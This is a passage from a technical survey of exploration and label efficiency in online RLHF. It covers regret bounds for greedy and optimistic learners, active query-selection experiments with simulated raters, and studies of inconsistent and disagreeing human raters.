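η e^(2η) ln T ln(NT/δ),

and they extended the result to comparisons. Apart from logarithms, this differs from KL-UCB's bound in having e^(2η) where that bound has D. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when η is below about ½ ln D, which is 4.2 if D is 4,096 and 6.9 if D is a million. Under a weaker penalty, optimism has the better guarantee.

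Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the fast rate is not specific to the KL penalty. Under any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, the loss is at most proportional to the squared error. In their model, preferences depend on d features of each response, and greedy sampling has regret of order

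η d⁴ (ln T)² / C.

This contains no exponential factor, but C depends on how well the available responses cover the features, and the proof assumes that C is above zero. This assumption plays the same role as the limits on π(a)/ρ(a) in Wu and colleagues' analysis. The dependence on d is also steep, since d⁴ is about 280 trillion with 4,096 features.

### Judging only the top-ranked response

The regret in these results depends on the learner's whole random policy. A developer who will use the reward model only to pick the best response needs only a weaker guarantee. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) therefore studies temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by always giving the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the truly best one. Temperature controls how random a language model's output is, and at zero the model always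 gives its top choice.

Kang proves that a greedy learner's total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, provided that the best response has a clear margin over the second best. A poll shows why. If people prefer one response to another 75 to 25, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the wrong one is ahead after n independent answers is at most e^(−n/8). Summing over every n shows that the wrong response leads in fewer than 8 rounds on average. For a 55 to 45 preference, the same bound is about 200. For the same reason, an offline learner's expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes a fixed number of extra labels.

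Lai and Robbins had shown that ordinary regret must grow at least logarithmically. That bound does not apply to temperature-zero regret, which leaves out the inferior responses that the greedy learner keeps showing raters. Like best-arm identification, this measure suits private labelling, but not a service whose users receive the sampled responses.

The margin must hold for every reward function that the learner considers, as well as for the true one. Kang defends this by arguing that users may not reliably notice smaller differences. But near ties are common among a language model's responses, and the proof of a fixed limit doesn't apply to them, although choosing the worse of two nearly tied responses loses little reward.

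The limit can also be very high. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 when η is 1 and 26 billion when η is 3. The offline guarantee does not contain this factor, but both guarantees depend on how much worse a wrong reward function predicts comparisons between the reference policy's responses than the true one does. If the reference policy produces the best response one time in a million, almost none of those comparisons include it, and both guarantees require a very large number of labels.

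Kang simulated the greedy learner on a problem with six responses and η between 1 and 3. Temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. The problem was favourable, because the program had rejected 46 others in which the best response's lead over the second best was too small. In the problem it kept, that lead was at least 0.27 (equivalent to a 57:43 preference) and averaged 1.90 (87:13). However, the learner's set of reward functions included one in which all responses tie, which breaks the theorem's condition. The condition may therefore be stricter than necessary.

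### What the base model limits

When good responses are rare, the learner can need more labels and the model can have to generate more responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse these two requirements separately. They measure coverage by the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best regularised policy's probability to the reference policy's. In the one-in-a-million example with η = 20, this ratio is about a million.

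Online DPO labels every response it generates, and in the worst case the number of labels it needs is on the order of this coefficient. XPO, Xie and colleagues' optimistic version of DPO, needs on the order of d²/ε² labels when the policy depends on d known features, however poor the coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it must, in the worst case, draw on the order of this coefficient in responses. Deliberate exploration can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but it cannot remove the need to generate very many responses when the reference policy rarely gives a good one.

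Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. It generates many responses from the base model and uses them to narrow the search for responses worth labelling. They also prove that algorithms that change only how the policy is trained, such as XPO, cannot match this in a reasonable amount of computing time. The analysis covers a simple class of policies, comparable to a language model in which only the last layer can change.

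This would be a good trade for most developers, since RLHF already generates far more responses than raters label. Developers can manage with a reference policy that gives a good response once in a thousand tries, but not once in a trillion.

### Saturation and the choice of opponent

Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. Raters may be much closer to unanimous, for example when one answer to a mathematics problem is right and the other is wrong. Modelling that level of agreement requires a wide range of rewards, R, and many older bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with R. This factor is separate from the exponential factor that comes from the KL penalty, so a proof that removes one may leave the other in place.

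*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exp(R_max) factor to a proof step that converts errors in predicted preferences into errors in rewards. This step divides by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which multiplies the error by about 22,000 when the reward gap is 10. Chen and colleagues argue that the factor reflects a real weakness in how learners choose pairs.

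Suppose the reference policy's responses are worth 0, and the learner must determine which of two responses, worth 10 and 9, is better. Against a reference response, the two win 99.995% and 99.988% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 107,000 comparisons for each response, by the normal approximation. Against a response worth 8, they win 88% and 73% of the time, and about 50 comparisons each are enough.

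The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the opponent with a better one:

1. Start with the reference policy as the opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. After each answer, update the policy with the DPO loss and a bonus for policies that promise a high win rate against the opponent.
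3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and return to step 2.
4. Stop after about R stages.

Within a stage, the guarantee is on preference-based regret, the gap between the best policy's win rate against the opponent and the current policy's. When preference probabilities are linear in d features, this regret grows as √(dT), with no exponential factor. A high win rate against a weak opponent shows that the policy is better than the opponent by a certain amount, though it may not be nearly optimal. After about R such improvements, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative.

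The final policy comes within ε of the best ordinary reward after a number of labels of order

d R⁷ ln N / ε².

This is the first such bound under the Bradley–Terry model to grow polynomially with R, but R⁷ is still large. When R is 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while e^R is about 22,000. Ignoring other factors, R⁷ stays larger until R exceeds about 21. The proof also requires the KL penalty to shrink as more labels are collected, whereas Wu and colleagues keep it fixed.

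A test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model supports the argument about opponents. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO in two ways, drawing the opponent's response either from the latest policy or from the initial model. Between the second and third rounds, the trained model's win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when the latest policy supplied the opponent's response, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when the initial model did. A reward model judged these comparisons, so the test does not show how human raters would have judged them.

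### A greedy response and an optimistic comparator

SE-POPO's main guarantee applies to the final policy and does not limit how poor the responses are during learning. Zhang and colleagues designed SI-CDB (Saturation-Insensitive Contextual Dueling Bandits) to limit regret during learning as well. They measure two-arm regret, which is the sum of how far each of the two responses falls short of the best one.

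This measure suits the problem because two responses that are both nearly as good as the best must have similar rewards. If they fall short by 0.3 and 0.5, their rewards differ by 0.2, and raters' choices between them are informative. With one-arm regret, the first response can be excellent while the second is so poor that comparing them provides almost no information. Keeping both responses good can therefore speed up learning even for a developer who cares only about the first.

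In each round, SI-CDB does the following:

1. Fit a reward function r₁ to all past comparisons.
2. Choose the response a with the highest reward under r₁.
3. Keep every reward function r that fits the past comparisons nearly as well as r₁.
4. Choose as comparator the response b for which some r in this set gives the highest value of r₁(b) + 2[(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))].
5. Ask the rater to compare a and b.

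The expression in step 4 adds b's estimated reward to twice the amount by which the estimates may understate b relative to a. Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and a is the first. Given the data, the second could still be better than the first by up to 0.1, and the third by up to 0.5. The second then scores 0.8 + 2(0.2 + 0.1) = 1.4, and the third scores 0.3 + 2(0.7 + 0.5) = 2.7, so the learner compares the first with the third. If further answers show that the third is worse than the first by at least 0.6, its score falls to 0.3 + 2(0.7 − 0.6) = 0.5, and the learner compares the first with the second instead.

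With rewards between −B and B that are linear in d features, two-arm regret is at most of order

d√(BT) + d²B²/s²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where s is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a gap of 2B. The term that grows with √T contains no exponential factor. The proof obtains it by separating rounds in which the reward estimates are accurate from those in which they are not. The inaccurate rounds produce the other term, which grows only logarithmically with T but contains 1/s², or about e^(4B).

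That term can dominate the bound for a very long time. If B is 5 and there is a single feature, the term is about 12 billion. Regret in this case is at most 20 per comparison, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 600 million comparisons. The guarantee also assumes an exact search over all responses and all plausible reward functions in every round, which is impractical for a language model.

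### Which results conflict

The table compares what each learner's guarantee covers. KL-UCB learns from numerical rewards, and the others learn from comparisons.

| Learner | Source of exploration | What counts as loss | Guarantee | Remaining exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | Bonus for uncertainty | Shortfall from the best KL-regularised policy | Regret of order log T | None |
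| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | Randomness of the policies | The same, for the first response only | Regret of order log T | e^(2η) |
| Greedy sampling (Kang) | Randomness of the policy | Shortfall of the top-ranked response | Regret below a fixed limit | e^(8ηB) |
| SE-POPO | Bonus on win rate, with improving opponents | Shortfall of the final policy in ordinary reward | Order 1/ε² labels | None |
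| SI-CDB | Optimistic comparator | Shortfall of both responses in ordinary reward | Regret of order √T | e^(4B), in a term that grows slowly |

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different losses. A logarithmic bound on regularised regret does not improve on SI-CDB's √T bound, since the two learners target different policies. A constant bound on temperature-zero regret also does not mean that users would see few bad responses during training.

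Researchers disagree about where the second response in each pair should come from. Wu and colleagues draw it from the reference policy, which keeps the analysis simple and does no harm while rewards stay within a narrow range. Chen and colleagues give good reasons to expect these comparisons to become uninformative as the policy improves, and their DPO experiment supports this. Once the reference policy loses nearly every time, a developer with limited labels would do better to compare responses from recent policies.

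Whether to add deliberate exploration depends mainly on coverage, which a developer can check only partly by sampling responses from the reference policy. If a few hundred samples include some very good responses, greedy sampling will probably find and reinforce them. If they include none, better responses may still exist, but raters cannot identify them until the model produces them.

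## How many labels active exploration saves in experiments, 2024–2026

Theory does not establish how much a developer gains from deliberate exploration when the starting model already gives some good responses. The most successful experiments with language models reportedly needed between a tenth and a half as many labels, while others showed little effect. Part of the largest saving comes from updating the model as labels arrive rather than from choosing better queries. In all the experiments below, another model or a program supplied the labels instead of human raters.

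### Why online training did better than offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested what developers lose by training on a fixed set of labels, as basic DPO does. They took four public sets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and relabeled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they treated as the ground truth. The offline learner fitted its policy directly to the new labels. The online learner first fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then used it to label new pairs of responses that the policy produced during training.

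Neither learner had more labels from the true judge than the other, yet the online policy reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner, so poor tuning is an unlikely cause. They tested several other explanations:

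- Coverage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline learner on them. Only the order differed from the online run, but the offline learner improved little, except on general chat, where it came much closer to the online result.
- Quality of the responses. They trained an offline learner on pairs written by finished online policies. It ended up only slightly better than the starting model.
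- Accuracy. Offline policies, used as classifiers, picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the original pairs. Online policies stayed just under 50% and still wrote better responses.
- Size and loss function. The gap remained with larger policies and with a different kind of loss.

Drawing the pairs from a policy close to the starting model helped. Together with the shuffling result, this suggests that a comparison is most useful when the current policy is likely to give both responses. A little shuffling did no harm, so the data need not be exactly on-policy, which helps developers who collect labels in batches.

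The policies had only 770 million parameters. The advantage of online training also depends on the model that supplies the judgements. In the multilingual *CroCo* experiments, online DPO with a fixed reward model did worse than offline DPO.

The accuracy result also matters for active query selection because much of the theory measures how quickly a learner can fit a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a selection method whose bound on the number of labels needed is close to the minimum in its leading term. The paper does not establish how the reward model's performance affects the language model trained on it.

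### Choosing between responses from a fixed model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. Google's small Gemini Nano model generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the learner chose two for comparison. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater, sampling each preference from Bradley–Terry probabilities. They measured progress by having the learner's reward model pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt and the simulated rater compare it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

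The learner represented its uncertainty with an ensemble reward model. This consists of several small networks, called heads, that all read the same internal features of the language model but start from different random weights. There were ten heads here. Labels pull their predictions together, while a penalty for moving away from the starting weights keeps them apart where labels are scarce. Picking a head at random gives one plausible reward function, which is what Thompson sampling needs. The best method was double Thompson sampling:

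1. Pick a head at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick a head at random again and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2 up to 30 times, then fall back on a random second response.

Passive sampling, which compares two random responses, needed 30,000 queries to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. The advantage of double Thompson sampling seemed to grow with the number of queries. A method that favoured responses with high estimated rewards but ignored uncertainty did better than passive sampling and worse than double Thompson sampling.

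The researchers also tried infomax, which compares the two responses whose predicted preference varies most between heads. It did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. A likely reason is that infomax kept refining its estimates of responses that earlier answers had shown to be poor.

Every learner's win rate eventually levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. Their method also needs 100 responses for every prompt it answers, because it trains only the reward model.

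### Choosing responses while the policy learns

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, combined an ensemble with a policy that changes during training. Their agent, SEA, summarized Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and at most 50,000 queries. For each post, the current policy wrote 20 summaries. One of the ensemble's 20 heads, picked at random, chose the first summary for the comparison. The second was the summary whose predicted result against the first varied most between heads.

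SEA reached the same win rates with a fifth to a half as many queries as a passive online learner, which compared random responses from its current policy. This is a stricter baseline than offline training, but only part of the gain came from the choice of queries. After the first 1,000 samples, SEA's ensemble supplied about 30% of the labels used to train the policy. Without these artificial labels, SEA still beat the passive learner, but by a smaller margin.

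SEA's rule for choosing the second summary is meant for paid annotators. For a service with real users, Liu and colleagues recommend double Thompson sampling, which tries to make both responses good. In their experiments, double Thompson sampling showed the best responses during learning, but SEA's rule produced the best final policy. Choosing purely for uncertainty came second on the final policy and last on the responses shown.

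This reverses part of the earlier result, in which double Thompson sampling ended well ahead of infomax. Liu and colleagues note that two equally good responses give DPO a weak training signal, which did not matter when the language model was fixed. Once the policy is updated, it also stops producing many of the poor responses on which infomax would otherwise waste queries. The best rule for choosing queries therefore depends on how the developer will use the raters' answers.

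### Small and unstable effects

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler method that needs no ensemble. DPO implies a reward for every response, and the learner requested labels for the pairs with the largest gap between the two implied rewards, because a wrong prediction on such a pair leads to a large correction. GPT-4 supplied the labels in rounds of 128, and the researchers repeated each run nine times.

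| Task | Labels | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% |
| | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% |
| | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| | 512 | 56% | 60% |

Little difference was possible in the first round because the policy equals the reference policy before training, so every implied reward is zero and there are no gaps to rank. Standard errors for summaries were around one percentage point, so only the last of those three differences is clear. Another rule, which chose the prompts where the language model's output was least predictable, did little better than random selection.

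Ji, He and Gu used the opposite rule: they asked raters about pairs with small gaps and let the model label pairs with large gaps itself. Muldrew and colleagues found that the model was confidently wrong on many pairs with large gaps. Automatic labels would have reinforced those mistakes.

Liu and colleagues retested this method and XPO, the optimistic version of DPO, with updates after about every 128 labels. Choosing the largest gap saved many labels with the smallest model but almost none with the 6.9-billion-parameter one. XPO slightly improved the smallest model's final result but fell short at larger sizes. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the source of labels, SEA still did best, but XPO now beat passive online training, and the largest-gap rule learned quickly at first and then fell behind.

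According to Liu and colleagues, Nirjhar Das and colleagues proposed asking about the pair with the most uncertain preference, but drew the responses from a fixed policy. Liu and colleagues tested choosing purely for uncertainty, and their results suggest that this rule is reasonable for paid annotators, though not the best one.

A developer can also choose which prompts to ask about. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, estimated an optimistic and a pessimistic value for the best available response to each prompt, and chose the prompts where the two were furthest apart. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much its predictions changed. In eight combinations of model and dataset, the method usually beat random selection late in training, but the researchers describe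 the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few repetitions.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of four methods

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger saving. The team trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. The preferences came from a reward model that Google had based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The experiment had four arms.

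| Arm | Source of the responses | When the policy changes | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Every 64 labels | The two of 16 on which the heads disagree most |

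After each round, the periodic arm fits a new reward model to all the labels collected so far and trains a new policy from the starting model. The two online arms instead adjust the existing reward model and policy after every batch of 64 comparisons.

The reward model lets the online learner train the policy on more than the labeled pairs. After updating the reward model, the learner trains the policy on the pair that the rater saw and on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16. It then trains the policy similarly on another 64 prompts, using only estimated rewards. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, as online DPO does, but could not make this competitive.

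#### Choosing the pair

The information-directed arm adds an ensemble of 100 heads to the reward model. Each head contains two small networks with random starting weights. Training adjusts only one of them, which helps keep the heads different where labels are scarce. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. A separate head provides the reward estimates used to train the policy.

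For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which makes 120 possible pairs. The rater sees the pair for which the 100 heads' predicted preferences have the highest variance. Christiano and colleagues chose clips in a similar way, using three reward models.

Like expected information gain, this variance is zero if every head predicts an even split. In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in food is positive or negative. The variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

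This rule is essentially infomax, which did poorly in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment. Here the responses come from a policy that keeps improving, as they did in SEA, where choosing queries for their uncertainty also worked well.

#### Preventing a collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a lower final win rate. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by changing the signal that trains the policy. If the reward model gives response a the probability p of beating response b, the signal for a is

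p − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair appears in both orders, so without ε the two signals cancel. If p is 0.8, they are +0.3 for a and −0.3 for b. With an ε of 0.05, for example, they become +0.35 and −0.25.

A possible explanation is that lowering a bad response's probability does not determine which other responses gain it, and some of it may go to text no rater has judged. The nudge favours responses the policy has produced. Tang and colleagues had seen a related problem, in which even preferred responses in the original data became less likely during training, especially offline.

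The algorithm also penalizes the learner for moving away from an average of its recent versions. The proofs that greedy sampling explores enough do not cover this algorithm, because they rely on a fixed reference policy to stop any of that policy's responses from becoming too rare.

#### Where the tenfold saving comes from

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed arm matched the win rate that the offline arm reached with 200,000. That comparison combines the effects of newer responses, frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs. The online arm shares all of these except the choice of pairs, so comparing it with the information-directed arm shows what active query selection contributes. The information-directed arm also uses a more complex head to estimate rewards, but this kind of head did not improve the other arms.

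All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed arm did best. Asghari and colleagues calculate a ratio only between that arm and offline training, so their tenfold figure includes the gain from updating online and overstates the benefit of choosing queries. Liu and colleagues compared active and passive online learners and found that the active ones needed two to five times fewer labels, with some help from artificial labels. If choosing queries saved as much in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, updating online would account for a further factor of two to five. This is only a rough estimate because the models and tasks differ so much.

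Few large developers would save the full factor of ten, because they already collect new labels on updated models. The relevant baseline for them is the periodic arm. The experiment would also be hard for others to repeat, because the prompts are private and the paper deliberately omits some necessary details.

Another drawback is waiting time. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round depends on the answers from the one before. This would take 13 days of continuous work if raters returned each batch in an hour, and more than ten months if they took a day. The periodic arm could collect 200,000 labels in eight rounds.

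#### The projection to a million labels

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion, a thousandfold saving. They fitted a curve to each arm's win rate after n labels,

w(n) = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. A larger b means faster improvement. If the information-directed arm has constants a₁ and b₁, and the offline arm a₂ and b₂, the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate is

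m = a₂ (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₂).

The saving, m/n, therefore grows as a power of n when b₁ is larger than b₂. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂.

The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. The projection goes five times beyond the largest experiment for the active learner and 5,000 times beyond it for the offline learner, so small errors in b₂ would change the result enormously. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, whereas those in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment levelled off.

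### A bonus for pairs unlike past ones

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method, DEPO, which does not use an ensemble. DEPO calculates how well past comparisons cover a new pair using the quantity w from the linear theory, with 512 numbers from the language model's internal state as the features of a response. The learner then adds a bonus to the DPO objective that is larger for pairs that past comparisons cover poorly.

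The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. They compared DEPO with iterative DPO, XPO and POPO, Chen and colleagues' method, which improves the opponent in stages. The table gives results after the third round.

| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
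| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 |

The reported uncertainties are about 0.4 to 0.7 points, so DEPO's lead over POPO could be due to chance on any one of these tests. Its lead over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, is much clearer. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, DEPO and XPO tied at 78.4. The experiment compares results after the same number of rounds and does not measure how many labels DEPO would save.

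It does provide some evidence on where the second response should come from. After three rounds, the average reward on general prompts was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, but only −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the initial model. This supports Chen and colleagues' argument that the initial model becomes an uninformative opponent.

In a separate test on programming problems, the preferred program was the one that passed more test cases. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with at most 58.4% and 15.2% for the other methods. On hard problems, it was ahead by only 0.3 points. This feedback does not imitate a person, so the result is relevant to active exploration but not to the reliability of raters.

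### What simulated raters leave out

The table shows where the answers came from in each experiment and who judged the trained model.

| Experiment | Source of answers during training | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Preference model fitted to a larger model's labels | The larger model |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | The same model |
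| Liu and colleagues, main tests | Public reward model | The same model |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward model, or test cases for code | The same reward model, public benchmarks or test cases |

Simulated raters make it practical to repeat an experiment with several methods, but using the same model to label the training comparisons and judge the results creates a bias. Suppose the model slightly overrates long responses. A learner that needs fewer labels to fit the model's preferences will also need fewer to pick up this error, and its win rate will rise as it writes longer responses, though people might not prefer them. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that a reward model's scores could rise while human preference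 for the summaries fell.

The simulated raters in Asghari and colleagues' experiment also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the learner's reward model assumes the same form. Keswani and colleagues' simulations showed that active selection can lose most of its advantage when the learner has the wrong model of how people decide. Asghari and colleagues' experiment could not show a loss from this cause, because its learner had the right model.

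These simulated raters do make random mistakes. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, asking the same question twice produced the same answer only 62% of the time on average, as if raters split about 75 to 25 on every query. The researchers interpret this as disagreement between different people. But each answer depends only on the two rewards and fresh randomness, so the simulator doesn't model raters who get tired or change their standards over time.

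It also takes no extra effort on difficult comparisons, whereas active selection changes which comparisons a rater sees. A comparison between "Positive" and "Neutral" is easy to read. In Asghari and colleagues' other example, the prompt asks why the US government ordered people to hand in their gold in 1933. Both responses in the chosen pair give the same reason but support it with different arguments, each several sentences long. A person would have to check those arguments against the article, and might well choose the response that looks more thorough.

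Careless answers to actively chosen queries can cancel the savings in labels. If raters answer a share q of these queries by coin toss, settling a close preference takes about 1/(1 − q)² times as many labels. Assuming raters answer randomly chosen queries normally, a twofold saving disappears when q reaches about 29%, a fivefold saving at 55% and a tenfold saving at 68%. The larger savings could therefore withstand a good deal of random error, but they might not withstand a mistake that most raters share, because the learner would adopt it sooner.

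Testing this with people would be expensive for a university but not for a large AI company. With 20,000 human labels each, the online and information-directed arms would together use about 3% as many labels as Meta collected for Llama 2. Having other people judge the results would take additional labels.

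## Raters who are inconsistent, disagree or mislead, 2020–2026

Most of the guarantees and simulations so far assume that raters' answers reflect one fixed reward plus independent random noise. But real raters contradict themselves, disagree about which response is better, change their minds, and sometimes have a reason to lie. Theorists have algorithms for most of these problems, but it is often impossible to tell from the answers alone which problem is present.

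### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not record a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- Non-attitude. The rater has no view and answers only because the task requires it.
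- Constructed preference. The rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what happens to stand out.
- Measurement artifact. The rating reflects a fault in the task or a slip, such as not reading the response.
- Genuine preference. The rater holds a real view, which usually survives the passage of time and a change of wording.

Telling inconsistency apart from disagreement between raters requires repeated judgements from the same person, which most preference datasets lack. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful prompts were. They paired very similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. A robustness check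 gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 55% of about 44,000 pairs, apparently because it draws on a wider pool.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that can seem either balanced or evasive. The classification depends on the researchers' judgement of whether an item could support a real preference, and the shares describe only inconsistent ratings.

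PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. Some of these differences cancel out when scores are averaged across raters. Two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. But two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65. If those requests are equivalent, the wording caused the gap, and collecting more scores won't remove it.

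### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects majority judgements of harm. They divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores. A high ratio counted as inconsistency. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those above it. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority classification, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

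The procedure drew five raters at a time and set the cut-off at 50 points. The paper's appendix reports 17 changed prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters was used and 11 when only the less consistent half was, but does not explain how these counts fit with the 18.6%.

The choice of raters can therefore change many harm labels, but the experiment does not show which labels are right. The filter may also remove some careful raters, because someone who distinguishes mild from serious requests within a theme will have a higher ratio than someone who treats the whole theme as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a reward model. They acknowledge that their analysis of wording used only seven pairs of prompts, that one researcher decided how each pair should compare, and that the effect on trained models is unknown. They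 also accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than scoring single items, which is what raters did in both datasets.

A company cannot easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, and it persisted among people who passed attention checks. To measure it, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250. Repeating items does not detect raters who consistently apply the wrong criterion, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

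### Why raters disagree

Consistent raters can still disagree with one another. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the datasets MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The published version of HelpSteer2 omitted the pairs with high disagreement.

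The researchers listed causes of disagreement based on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, then used another 50 from each to check that they applied the list the same way. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
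| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements. Most disagreements arose because raters had different tastes or read the request differently, so training raters better would not remove them.

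Standard reward models largely hide these divisions. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average difference of 1.57 points on a five-point scale when raters agreed on the better response. When some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, it still predicted 1.34. A language model trained on such rewards learns to favor one side of a divided question almost as strongly as it learns a preference that raters share. Zhang and colleagues instead used every rater's answer to train reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

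### Two groups that look like a coin toss

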